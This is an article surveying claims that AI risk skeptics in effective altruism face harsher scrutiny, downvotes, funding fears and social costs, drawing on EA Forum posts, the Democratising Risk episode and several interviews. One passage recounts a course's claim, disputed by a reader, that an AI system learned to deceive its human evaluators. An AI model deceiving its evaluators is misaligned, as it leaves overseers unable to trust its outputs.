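# Claims that AI risk skeptics face harsher scrutiny and social costs in effective altruism

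## The complaint, the people who make it and how it could be tested

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members donate to and build careers in global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Many of them think the most pressing catastrophic risk is that advanced AI might kill most people or take control of the future away from humanity. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

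In effective altruism (EA), an AI risk skeptic is someone who thinks that AI catastrophe or early AGI is much less likely than EA members usually believe, or that the case for worry is poorly supported. Some skeptics in and near the movement complain that they lose reputation, money or friends when they voice their doubts. Other members answer that the movement gives skeptics a generous hearing.

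Most of the movement's public argument takes place on the EA Forum, a discussion site run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. It shares some members and software with LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score is the item's karma. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page, a strong vote moves the score by 1 to 16 points, depending on the voter's own karma. Posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page for longer. Comments also have an agreement vote, which doesn't affect karma, so a reader can upvote a comment as useful and still mark it as wrong.

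Funding for AI safety is concentrated. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder associated with EA. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest built partly on estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's total AI safety giving at about $400 million for 2025. Longview Philanthropy is next with about $60 million. A researcher who fears offending the largest funder therefore has few alternatives of similar size, and that fear can change what people write even if the funder would not have minded.

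### Four claims and a counterclaim

The complaint combines four claims. The first is that readers and reviewers demand more evidence for skeptical arguments than for equally good arguments for alarm, which is known as asymmetric scrutiny. The second is that Forum users downvote skeptical posts and comments because of their conclusions. The third is that skepticism puts grants at risk, either because funders dislike it or because colleagues assume funders will. The fourth is that it damages careers and friendships. For instance, two researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk studies described losing friends and mentors over their paper.

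One of these claims can be true while another is false. A post could earn 200 karma while a hiring manager quietly stops considering its author. A funder could pay for a critique that commenters then attack harshly. There may also be a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they expect a penalty, whether or not it would come. Private warnings about funders are good evidence that people are afraid, but much weaker evidence that any funder ever turned a skeptic down.

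The counterclaim is that EA rewards and even celebrates skeptical work. The easiest evidence to find is the scores of posts listed on the EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* page. As of September 2026, Nuño Sempere's "highly personal skepticism braindump" of 2023 had 442 points, Lukas Trötzmüller's account of why some EA members doubt AI safety had 293, Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk had 287, and a critique of an AI forecast by the pseudonymous writer titotal had 286. Open Philanthropy also awarded prizes in 2023 for work that challenged its own views on AI.

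Some first-hand testimony also counts against the complaint. Michaël Trazzi, who posted interviews with skeptical researchers, wrote that he "did not feel any pushback" on the Forum for suggesting that skeptics might be right. He added that he had not intended to suggest this, and wanted to show how machine learning researchers and people worried about AI could talk constructively. Passing on someone else's doubts is probably safer than arguing for one's own. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, writes in his letter that he was "initially skeptical" that his colleagues' AI work was as important or tractable as they thought. His doubts did not keep him from the top job, but he spent most of those years on global health and has since moved towards his colleagues' view. His career is therefore weak evidence of what happens to people who work on AI and remain skeptical.

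The high scores refute the strongest version of the complaint, that voters bury all dissent. They don't rule out a milder version, because a post with 287 points might have earned 400 had it argued the other way. The same page also lists skeptical posts at or below zero, including one from December 2022 that argued AGI is not close and ended on −8 with 24 comments.

### Four kinds of skeptic

The Forum's definition of AI risk skepticism covers any doubt about the arguments that advanced AI "poses a catastrophic or existential risk". Who counts as a skeptic also depends on the comparison group. When Zed Tarar, a newcomer, posted *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* in November 2023, one commenter, who claimed to be a skeptic by EA standards but probably not by the general public's, wrote that such posts "should be welcomed on the Forum". Tarar's post received a second warm welcome and several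 long, civil replies but finished on a modest 30 points, so friendly replies don't guarantee a high score.

At least four kinds of people fall under the label, and readers have reasons to treat them differently.

Insiders with low estimates of AI risk share the movement's vocabulary and most of its assumptions, but disagree about the probability. Vasco Grilo, a prolific Forum contributor, bet another user €10,000 that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. The post announcing the bet has 202 points.

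People who doubt that AGI is near may accept that it would be dangerous once built. They dispute the urgency, and therefore the plans and budgets that assume little time is left. James Fodor's "Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030", from May 2025, has 134 points.

Some critics object to how the field reaches its conclusions. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (January 2026, 16 points), the user fergusq complained that forecasts of early AGI rest on stories, improvised models and evidence about something else. This criticism is harder to accept calmly than a lower estimate of the risk, because it implies that colleagues have been careless for years.

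Outside opponents have no standing in the movement and may want it to fail or change course. Their work often reaches the movement through other people. In January 2026, Grilo posted a link on the Forum to "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by the company Mechanize, and the post received 108 points and 91 comments. No one knows how it would have done if a stranger from the company had posted it.

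They also differ in what they can lose. An outside opponent has no EA grant to forfeit and little use for karma. An employee of an EA charity has a salary, a social circle and perhaps a visa tied to the movement, but also years of goodwill. If well-liked insiders are received warmly, an average over all skeptics could easily hide harsh treatment of people who criticize methods.

### The comparison every claim needs

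Any claim of unfair treatment rests on a comparison, usually unstated, with how an equally good and equally polite argument for the opposite conclusion would have been received.

Suppose Ana, a new user, posts an essay arguing that the chance of AI catastrophe this century is below 1 percent. It gets 12 karma, and she concludes that the Forum punishes doubt. On the same day Ben, also new, posts an essay of the same length and care arguing that the chance is above 50 percent. If Ben gets 60 karma, Ana has a complaint worth pursuing, though one pair could still be luck. If he gets 10, voters were paying little attention to essays by new users, and hers did slightly better than his. Ana can't distinguish these cases from her own score alone. The same score could also result from different voting patterns, such as a dozen one-point upvotes, or 60 points of upvotes and 48 points of downvotes,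 which would suggest strong disagreement about the post.

Readers also can't see why people voted as they did. Under the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, voting is generally private, and moderators look up who voted only when they suspect abuse such as mass downvoting. The guide lists "I disagree with this opinion" as a bad reason for a strong downvote, and agreement as a bad reason for a strong upvote. Otherwise, users may mostly vote by whatever criteria they prefer, within the rules against abuse. Readers therefore can't tell from a skeptical post's low score whether voters followed the guide.

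Real posts are never matched as neatly as Ana's and Ben's. They differ in quality, tone, topic, date and the author's fame, and each of these can move a score without any bias against skeptics. For example, the EA Forum page has three critiques of AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive within a few years. Titotal's critique, from June 2025, has 286 points and takes about 40 minutes to read. Two posts by Oscar Davies from July 2026, each two or three minutes long, stood at 0 and −2. All three criticise the same forecast, so their skeptical stance cannot explain the gap of almost 290 points. The author's reputation, the depth of the work and the year between the posts could each help explain it.

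Posts from different years are hard to compare, for more than one reason. Fodor's five-part critique of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, earned between 3 and 22 points per part in December 2018, far fewer than his 2025 post on AGI timelines, although he was arguing the same side in both. The evidence has also changed. Berger wrote in March 2026 that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. A post denying rapid progress might therefore be received less well in 2026 than in 2022 because readers have seen more evidence against it, even if they treat dissent the same way.

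Quality is the hardest of these to hold fixed. One reader of fergusq's post wrote that they disagreed with it and were also downvoting it as "not a helpful contribution". They said fergusq demanded academic consensus but cited only two blog posts against AI 2027 and named no specific flaw from either. These complaints about quality are fair to raise, but they came from someone who rejected the conclusion, and people tend to find more flaws in arguments whose conclusions they reject. Another commenter thought the skeptic was the one imposing an undue burden of proof.

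If Forum readers are biased, their ratings of quality will be biased too, and adjusting karma for those ratings would remove the effect being studied. A better test would use raters from both camps, or people with no stake in the dispute. Toby Tremlett, one of the Forum's moderators, was less concerned in an April 2025 *Poll* on vote weights. He wrote that when he sees posts voted below zero he agrees "the majority of the time", and that he does not see strong downvotes mostly suppressing good work. His impression carries some weight because he has read a great many posts, but it is one person's judgement of quality, and he helps run the site.

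Votes at least leave a public number. For the rest of the complaint, much of the comparison takes place in private.

| Claim | Fair comparison | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Higher evidential bar | Objections to two papers with equally strong support and opposite conclusions | Reviewers' private comments |
| Downvotes | Karma of two posts alike in quality, tone, author, topic and date | Who voted, and why |
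| Lost funding | Decisions on two applications of equal merit | Rejected applications, and those nobody sent |
| Career and social costs | Later jobs and friendships of two people with similar records | Offers and invitations that never came |

### The people missing from the record

Even a perfect comparison of posts would miss the skeptics who left the movement early or never wrote anything. This produces a selection effect, a bias that arises because some people or arguments are more likely than others to be heard.

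*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's description of one way it could work. People meet an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments. How convincing a round seems to them is its true strength plus a random error. Those who find it unconvincing leave, and the rest stay for the next round. Suppose 100 people start, there are four rounds, and each round convinces 60 percent of the people who hear it. About 22 people reach the last round and 13 accept it, so most of those who know the whole case believe it, although 87 of the original 100 rejected some step. Each skeptic who left objected to a step that most listeners found reasonable, so each objection looks weak to the believers when they consider it alone.

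Nobody in this example was rude to a skeptic or refused anyone a grant, so a shortage of skeptics among people who know the arguments well is poor evidence of hostility. It is equally poor evidence that the skeptics were wrong. But hostility could make the filter stronger. In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, the user 1a3orn points out that an abrasive leader gets fewer refutations because fewer critics bother to read on.

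Raemon, another LessWrong user, replied that the quality of the critics' engagement had mattered more to him. Over about four years he read skeptical responses, and many seemed to miss the main points, which made him more concerned about AI. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence for the original arguments, but held that the filter limits how much anyone can learn from them. The filter may even help produce the bad replies, because a person who finds the case silly on first hearing has little reason to spend years working out what is wrong with it. The skeptics who do respond will therefore often be less prepared than the believers they answer.

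The absence of people who left or never posted also distorts testimony about how skeptics are treated. Skeptics who still post may be the ones who met the least trouble, or who mind it least, and their reports would make the movement look kinder than it is. But people with a grievance have more reason to write about their experience than people who had an uneventful time. Forum archives cannot show which distortion is larger. Finding out would require interviews or anonymous surveys that include people who left and people who considered writing a skeptical post but decided against it.

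## What skeptics say happened to them

The fullest account of how people can suffer for criticizing EA from inside it dates from December 2021 and is only partly about AI. It comes from the two researchers who lost friends and mentors over a paper, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both institutes studied threats of human extinction and of comparably bad, permanent losses. When the paper was ready, Cremer announced it on the EA Forum and described how colleagues had reacted to the drafts.

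### The *Democratising Risk* case

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that their field had grown up around one cluster of ideas, which they named the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism (there is value in humans becoming something more than human), total utilitarianism (the right act produces the most total well-being) and strong longtermism (for some choices, the effects on the very distant future matter most). They considered the approach unrepresentative of what most people value, weak in its methods and risky to rely on. They pointed out that under its original definition of existential risk, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a worst-case outcome, alongside extinction in a nuclear war. They wanted scholars to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the ethics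 of extinction, and to make policy advice more democratic.

A reader could accept all of this and still think AI will probably kill everyone. The case is therefore evidence of how EA treats people who criticize its methods and moral assumptions, and only indirect evidence of how it treats people who think AI is safer than their colleagues do.

In their paper, Cremer and Kemp criticised the worldview of Open Philanthropy, which funded Cremer's institute. They wrote that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach in his essays. In a footnote, they recorded that Open Philanthropy had given the institute more than $14 million and had made $196 million of grants on potential risks from AI, not all of them about existential risk.

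Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper the pair had ever written. The published text was version 28. Roughly 20 or more people had reviewed it, and the pair had sought out about half of them because they were likely to be skeptical of the argument. Cremer wrote that the pair lost "friends, collaborators, and mentors" over disagreements about whether the paper should be published, whether EA funders would then refuse to support them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

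Some reviewers accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking rigour and harbouring bad intentions. Others told them that EA was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or at least did not dominate. According to Cremer, these same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Many of them were senior scholars, and they said in private that anyone who criticised central figures in EA might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

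Cremer does not report that any funder threatened anyone, and she wrote of the scholars' concerns, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She objected that a field in which people feel this way is neither free nor fair, whatever the funders would do. Her account shows that senior people acted on their fear, but it does not show how Open Philanthropy would have responded. She reports the broken friendships at first hand, though the former friends have not given their side.

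Cremer also wrote that many of the EA members who reviewed the paper "exemplified the ideal", because they judged it on its arguments, disagreed respectfully and made it better. But she thought the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. Her impression was based on about 20 people, half of them picked because they were likely to disagree. Those who identified most strongly with EA may also have known the criticised work best.

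She also complained of uneven scrutiny. She wrote that reviewers heavily contested the paper's case for democracy even though a large literature supports it, while the field had adopted the idea of differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

Afterward, many EA members privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for "standing in the firing line". Some said they had reached the same conclusions on their own but asked not to be named. Cremer and Kemp had themselves considered publishing anonymously. These private messages are probably the best evidence in the account for a chilling effect, since each came from someone who agreed with a criticism but had decided not to voice it publicly. Cremer did not say how many there were.

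### How the Forum replied

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, replied in the comments while on holiday, having only skimmed the paper. He wrote that it pained him to hear that the authors had worried about funding and that people had discouraged them from publishing. He said he was "excited to fund or otherwise encourage" in-depth critical work on EA, longtermism or the practical conclusions people draw from them. He invited anyone who wanted money or other help for such work to write to him, and said he would try to consider suggestions, or pass them to others, by the end of January. One reader called this "a beautifully accepting response to criticism".

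The scholars who had urged silence had evidently misjudged how at least one of the movement's leaders would respond in public. MacAskill's offer was also specific enough for readers to hold him to it. But it did nothing about the lost friends and mentors, and a public welcome from one leader doesn't show how funders treat critics in private.

Other commenters questioned the story itself. One thought part of it sounded like people had been asked to critique a paper and had done so. Telling an author that a central concept is mistaken is ordinary reviewing, even when it hurts. Telling an author not to publish because a donor might mind is not, and the same commenter agreed that any opposition to writing the paper would be a problem. Cremer described both kinds of response, but only the second supports her complaint about fear.

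A commenter in the thread also gave nervous readers a new reason to worry by arguing that funding is a privilege and that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose it, and sooner if those arguments also harm EA causes. The commenter said that the point was abstract and that *Democratising Risk* did not justify cutting anyone's funding. Others replied that funders would find it hard to tell poor work from work whose conclusions they disliked. One of them said that if strong versions of the commenter's view were common in EA, Cremer and Kemp's claims would be more believable.

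The worry about harm is especially awkward for AI risk skeptics. A funder who sincerely believes catastrophe is likely has a reason to withhold support from a skeptical essay, however good it is, because it could do great damage by persuading donors to relax. Skeptics know this, but they cannot easily find out which funders reason that way.

A couple of months later, *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism* said that Cremer's story was no surprise. Its writer had wanted to suggest improvements to EA organisations but held back, expecting someone to see any suggestion as attempted sabotage. The writer denied being personally afraid of how others would respond, but said that members had come to fear one another, which made contributing "too much of a hassle". Outsiders cannot tell whether a critic is tired or frightened, and reassurance from a funder would help only if the critic is frightened.

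### Doubt among friends

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen wrote about AI directly in April 2022 and reported no penalty. She was a data scientist with a master's degree in machine learning who organised EA Finland in her spare time. She had read the two books her friends recommended, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and much preferred Russell's. She had also taken a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, but she still could not say whether she believed the case for AI risk, or why her friends did.

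During the course she noticed that she was no longer taking part as herself, but in what she called a "me but AI safety compatible" mode. She used the field's slang, often referred to things she had read and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. After each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. The mode let her have conversations that her real confusion would have derailed, but it also cut her off from her own intuitions, so new arguments changed only the opinions of the person she was pretending to be.

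Hyvärinen was present and talking, so an observer would have counted her as broadly in agreement, and the record would not show this kind of chilling effect.

She also feared that friends might think badly of her if she had no coherent view, or suspect that she did not really care about humanity's future. She worried that readers might be angry that she had disliked *Superintelligence*, and that if she later wanted a job in AI safety, people might refuse to work with her because she had once voiced doubts. She was anticipating these reactions, and her closest evidence for them was that she had heard people dismiss critics of EA as not understanding what they were talking about.

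Unlike almost everyone else in these accounts, she then checked with her EA friends, asking whether they would still be her friends if she decided to treat AI safety as unimportant and spend no more time on it. They talked for a few hours. Her friends said yes, and that they would still want her in the group, "at least unless I started to actively work against AI safety". She concluded that the demand for a coherent opinion came mostly from herself.

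Her friends had no trouble with a colleague who was privately unconcerned about AI risk, but they did not promise to be as accepting of one who worked against the cause. A skeptic who thinks EA spends far too much on AI, and says so in order to change the budget, might well count as working against it. The conversation also took place among people who already liked her, in a small national group far from the main funders.

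Hyvärinen's post, "How I failed to form views on AI safety", was received about as well as a doubter could ask for. It has 213 points and 72 comments on the EA Forum. The designer of the course she had taken suspected that she was unconvinced partly because she was applying unusually high standards of rigour, and encouraged her to keep doing so. She had objected to the course's claim that an AI system had learned to deceive its human evaluators, when in her view the humans had simply labelled images badly. The designer replaced the passage with more careful wording. But Hyvärinen was undecided and eager to learn, so many readers could reasonably hope to win her over. They have less reason to be patient with someone who has firmly decided against the cause.

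### Twenty-two interviews

Three months later, *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reported on interviews with 22 EA members who either did not think general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction or thought EA overrated AI safety. Trötzmüller had noticed in casual conversation that many members doubted the importance of AI safety, and recruited participants through a subreddit, two Slack channels and a Facebook group. The invitation asked for people who believed that AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown".

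Several interviewees harshly criticised the community. One said it looked like a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Another suspected an echo chamber, because many of the arguments traced back to a few respected thinkers and because people outside EA did not seem to reach the same beliefs independently. A third thought that working on AI risk brought status, and that people who had spent years on the problem would not want to admit it was less serious than they had thought.

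The interviewees came closest to describing pressure when they complained about careers. One said that the importance EA attached to AI made people with strong talents for other fields feel they had to work on it. Another worried that some members would feel guilty if they could not get one of the few jobs available. This pressure affects anyone choosing a career, whether or not they doubt AI risk, and it can exist without anyone punishing skeptics.

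None of the published quotations describes a lost job, grant or friend. But Trötzmüller built the interviews around two questions about AI and set out to collect arguments, not to learn how skeptics were treated, so someone who had lost a friend over the issue might not have mentioned it.

Most of the interviewees probably had no EA salary or grant to lose. About 30 percent spent an hour a week or less on anything related to EA, and only 15 percent, or roughly three people, spent more than 20 hours. Sixty percent had spent no more than 50 hours reading, thinking and talking about AI safety, which fits the idea that doubters drop out of the conversation early. When a reader asked whether the wording of the invitation might have skewed the results, Trötzmüller answered that the sample was "biased in many ways" and that nobody should treat it as representative. The interviews were meant to collect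 a variety of views, and they did, but they can't be used to estimate how common any experience is, least of all among people who depend on EA for a living.

### fergusq, 2022 and 2026

The user fergusq has been posting doubts about AI risk for longer than most. Their EA Forum post "Reasons for my negative feelings towards the AI risk discussion", from 1 September 2022, has 51 points and 10 comments. That is a respectable score for a post critical of a field in which many readers had built careers.

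By 2026, fergusq's complaints were about the Forum itself. In a dispute over posting limits that moderators had placed on Yarrow Bouchard, another skeptic, fergusq described having "pretty bad experiences" there. People who seemed not to have read fergusq's posts replied with bad-faith arguments, fergusq said, and other users upvoted those replies, which "strongly discourages me from participating at all".

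The main example is public, unlike the conversations in Cremer's story. In a critical reply to *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a commenter announced a downvote and called one of fergusq's own paragraphs a "narrative argument", the post's term for a story used in place of evidence. fergusq first thanked the commenter for the criticism and asked which part was a story. Later fergusq decided that the commenter had either not read the post or had misunderstood it on purpose, and pointed out that this was the most upvoted reply.

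fergusq has a point about the label. The paragraph contains no story, and the jab turned a term the post had defined into a vague insult. But the commenter had read closely enough to count the sources cited against AI 2027, so the charge of not reading looks wrong.

The rest of the thread was kinder than fergusq's summary suggests. Another commenter, who agreed that people predicting early AGI often overrate their methods, had several long exchanges with fergusq about what should count as evidence. fergusq grew impatient as well, accusing an opponent of splitting hairs and comparing their reasoning to creationists'. So the testimony is accurate about how the exchange felt but partly unreliable about what the other people did. The same could be true of accounts where the other side of the conversation was private, but readers can't check those.

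fergusq also thought the general quality of discussion on the Forum very low. If that is right, people who worry about AI presumably get careless replies too.

### Fear of funders

In *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* (January 2023, 94 points), RobertM was baffled by people's reluctance to voice criticisms. RobertM had moved to Berkeley about half a year earlier to work on LessWrong, and kept hearing about this reluctance. Most of these people were afraid of annoying an important funder, either by attacking ideas the funder supported or by questioning the funder's honesty. The second worry was topical because the crypto exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier, and the movement had lost one of its biggest sources of money.

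RobertM reported other people's fears and did not claim to share them. The post lists eight possible outcomes, based on whether someone publishes a criticism, whether the criticism is accurate, and whether the funder goes on to fund the person's work. People fear the two in which they publish and don't get the money. RobertM thought that people overestimate how likely these outcomes are and how bad they would be, and underestimate how much silence damages everyone else's understanding. RobertM argued that critics should accept the loss even if the worst happened, because others can respond to an intolerant funder only if they can see both the criticism and the refusal that followed.

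RobertM, a software engineer with years of industry experience, admitted that this is easier to say from some positions than others. If every EA funder and employer turned hostile, RobertM could return to industry, and family and friends in Los Angeles would be glad. A philosopher who has worked only at EA-funded institutes does not have that option.

To set an example, RobertM then argued publicly that EA conferences should not invite companies building better AI hardware to their career fairs, since better hardware would speed up dangerous technology. Evidently people who are more worried about AI than the institutions around them can also see a social cost in saying so. If both sides hold back, fear of speaking is weak evidence of a bias against skeptics in particular, because the fear may come from a few funders paying for most of the field.

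The most concrete cost in any of these accounts appears in the replies. One commenter had previously attributed other people's worries about losing jobs and grants to social anxiety. In 2022, the commenter applied on a whim to a central EA organisation that openly described itself as longtermist. It rejected the application straight away, explaining that the commenter was not "bought into longtermism", as a piece they had published made clear. The commenter found the organisation kind and professional throughout, but afterwards concluded that the people who worried had been "more correct than I previously thought".

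In this case the applicant saw the penalty directly, because the employer gave the reason. It is still unclear whether the rejection was unfair. An organisation that exists to promote longtermism can reasonably want staff who believe in it, much as an animal charity can prefer applicants who care about animals. The article that the organisation treated as a disqualification later went into the EA Handbook, the movement's introductory reading, as its critical piece on longtermism. The commenter was reluctant to tell the story in case it discouraged the organisation from giving honest reasons in future.

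In the discussion of *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a commenter who had criticised EA a good deal said that a critic has little to gain and possibly much to lose, because the funders of longtermist work are few and well connected to one another. He knew "lots of people" who did not find longtermism very plausible and had concluded that it would not be smart to say so, and he thought they were right. A tall man with a philosophy doctorate, he suspected that he came across as very confident, but said he still found criticising other parts of EA stressful every time.

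These accounts concern longtermism, which overlaps with concern about AI but is distinct from it. Someone can reject longtermism and still fear AI for the sake of people alive today, or accept longtermism and consider AI a minor threat. Much of the funding for both comes from the same sources, so the fear these accounts describe probably extends to AI skeptics, but the job rejection is not clear evidence of a penalty for AI skepticism.

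### Accounts that point the other way

Trazzi, who felt no pushback on the Forum, posted his interview with the researcher Blake Richards there in June 2022, and the post has 63 points. He assured a reader that he also spent a lot of time on posts by people who were concerned about AI, then wrote that talking to several skeptics had taught him things, including where the arguments for worry might be "wrong or simply overconfident". The assurance may have been mere politeness, or he may have felt that it was wise to show he had read the other side when airing skeptical views.

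A commenter on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a post about critics who use throwaway anonymous accounts, made a more general challenge. Writing as someone familiar with actual cases of retaliation, the commenter described the level in EA institutions as "totally-normal-for-white-collar-professional". The cases this person knew of had all started with power struggles inside organisations or with giving material support to an institution that others disliked, not with Forum posts. If these cases are typical, skeptics are right that people in EA sometimes retaliate but wrong about the cause. However, the commenter named no cases, and people who cut someone off over a blog post rarely say that is the reason.

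The same commenter doubted some of the testimony, arguing that people who post anonymously for fear of odd looks seem cowardly while those who fear for their jobs get sympathy, so both will say they fear for their jobs. Another participant in the burner accounts discussion was pleasantly surprised by how many EA members put their real names to unpopular opinions, since nearly everyone on most other forums uses a pseudonym.

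### How far testimony can go

Fear keeps some people quiet. The evidence for this does not depend on trusting any one author, because the accounts come from people who agree on little else. Cremer, RobertM and the philosopher with the doctorate all met people who were keeping quiet, but Cremer thought the fear discredited the field, RobertM thought it was exaggerated, and the philosopher thought it was rational.

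A chilling effect can persist even when few people are penalized. Imagine a researcher living on an $80,000 grant who has drafted a skeptical essay. She would enjoy publishing it, but no more than she would enjoy an extra $1,000. If she thinks she has a 2 percent chance of losing the grant by publishing, her expected loss is $1,600, so she doesn't publish. If the true chance is one in a thousand, her expected loss is only $80 and she ought to publish. But she could learn the true chance only by watching many people in her position publish, and they are holding back because they have made the same calculation.

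Funders can make this worse without penalising anybody. One Forum commenter complained that several grant programmes reject proposals without giving a reason, which may lead applicants to suspect personal or ideological bias and become extra cautious about what they say on the Forum. If a funder rejects a skeptic's proposal because it is weak but doesn't say so, the skeptic could be left with the same fear as if the funder had acted out of spite.

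Testimony cannot show how common penalties are. That would require counting both the skeptics who spoke up and those who suffered for it, and nobody has done either. Cremer and Kemp are two people describing what happened with one paper, and the applicant rejected by the longtermist organisation is one more person. The applicant's account is the only one of these in which an employer cited the author's views as its reason. The shortage of such cases doesn't show that penalties are rare either, because employers seldom state such reasons openly and people who still hope for a grant have good reason not to complain in public.

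Most of the detailed stories also date from the end of 2021 to the start of 2023, before EA's largest funder increased its AI spending to its present level. A skeptic today may have more money at stake than Cremer and Kemp did. fergusq's more recent complaint is about rude and careless replies and doesn't mention any funder.

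## Whether skeptical arguments are held to a higher standard of proof

Cremer and Kemp complained that reviewers demanded more evidence from them than the field had demanded of its own ideas, but outsiders can't read those reviews. Public arguments about AI are easier to examine because anyone can see what critics asked of each side. They may not be a fair sample, though, because someone has to think of an argument, find time to write it up and get it past critics before readers see it, and any of these steps may be harder for one side.

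### Who looks for the arguments

Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about the dangers of AGI, while no community had looked equally hard for arguments against. He quoted a casual discussion in which a fellow member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to Christian apologetics. The forecaster said that far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, so even a fair-minded believer will find a rebuttal to every common objection and conclude that the believers are winning. The forecaster added that defenders of evolution had compiled similar rebuttals to creationists, so having many rebuttals doesn't show that the view they defend is wrong.

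The filter that Philip Trammell described leaves few skeptics among the people who know the whole case for AI risk. If Sempere is right, some counterarguments may not exist, because the people who might have found them went to work on something else. He thought that if those people were forced to spend years on the question, they might produce a much more competitive case for skepticism.

Sempere is a mild skeptic. He put the chance of doom at around 10 percent, and he was criticizing people who put it at 70 or 80 percent or more. He also described pressure to accept an objection to Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which split the case for AI catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. This method tends to give low answers (six steps at 80 percent each come to only 26 percent), and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had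 objected that it is biased towards low estimates. Sempere felt that people around him expected him to treat the objection as settled, but he wanted to give some weight to the possibility that a catastrophe really does require several separate things to go wrong.

Some insiders agreed that the case for alarm had received too little criticism. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that people should have put more energy into critiquing the classic arguments, and restating them in terms of modern machine learning, in the few years after *Superintelligence* came out. He thought people in the community had deferred too much and had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic its prominent members were. Some people may therefore have deferred to a gloomier view than those members held.

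In 2024 titotal, who is skeptical of AI risk, also offered an explanation for why the criticism that does appear is so often bad. People who think AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to spend years warning others, and can be paid to do it, but skeptics have no such reason. Titotal put AI safety funding at about half a billion dollars and knew of practically no organisation devoted to skepticism. Those who attack the idea anyway tend to have some other motive, such as political hostility, dislike of a particular person or the fun of mocking something strange. A newcomer will therefore find angry or lazy critics on one side and polite professionals on the other, and may conclude that the professionals are right, though she would see much the same thing if they were wrong.

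One commenter doubted this, pointing out that early advocates of AI risk had worked on it even though doing so lowered their income and social standing. The commenter argued that careful work comes from people who love getting things right, whichever side they are on, and that paying a hostile critic would not make the critic careful. Another commenter defended a narrower version of the argument, saying that although motivation cannot make a careless writer careful, a careful writer needs it to write anything at all.

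Titotal asked readers to imagine how strong the skeptical case would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates. The post recommended promoting a good skeptical article over an equally good alarmed one, which titotal called "somewhat unfair treatment". That might correct for the shortage of skeptical writing, but it wouldn't help a reader judge how convincing any given article is. Titotal also suggested paying people chosen without regard to their views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had paid skilled forecasters to study AI risk and discuss it with people who were worried about it, and the forecasters' estimate of the risk was much lower than that of EA insiders. This approach avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, though the forecasters had less time than a specialist to learn the subject.

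### The reply from MIRI

The longest reply to Sempere came from Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. He thought people might well have spent more effort arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort against it was shallower, because people look for different arguments when they want to win a casual conversation than when they work on a question full-time.

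He also argued that unequal effort matters less in an old debate. Searching ten times as hard gives one side a large advantage when people are looking for the tenth argument, but very little when they are looking for the thousandth. Suppose, for example, that each side has ten good arguments to find, and each search turns up one of its ten at random. After 10 searches, the skeptics will have found between six and seven of theirs on average, while opponents who made 100 searches will have found practically all ten. After 50 searches, the skeptics will also have found nearly all of theirs, so opponents who made 500 will have almost no advantage.

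The model relies on two assumptions that aren't quite true of AI: that the list of good arguments stays the same, and that all of them are equally easy to find. Sempere had absorbed many arguments designed for systems that work very differently from modern language models, and he was unsure which still applied. When the technology changes, people have to redo some of the search for arguments, and unequal effort matters again. An argument that takes two years of technical work to find also won't turn up in a hundred casual conversations.

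Bensinger also argued that social pressure outside EA discourages people from raising concerns about AI risk. Machine learning researchers are the experts most people would defer to, they far outnumber AI safety researchers, and they have reasons to deny that their own work is dangerous. Academics in general risk sounding like cranks if they talk about AI killing everyone. He thought intellectual circles as a whole probably produced somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it.

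His description of the incentives inside EA was close to what skeptics complain about. He wrote that by 2023 the worries of EA's leaders and largest funders had created "both financial and social incentives to look similarly worried about AI". He thought the most comfortable position was to regard AI as a serious risk, but not as serious as MIRI did. By this account, the incentives worked against both very low and very high estimates of the risk, though he added that friend groups differed enormously.

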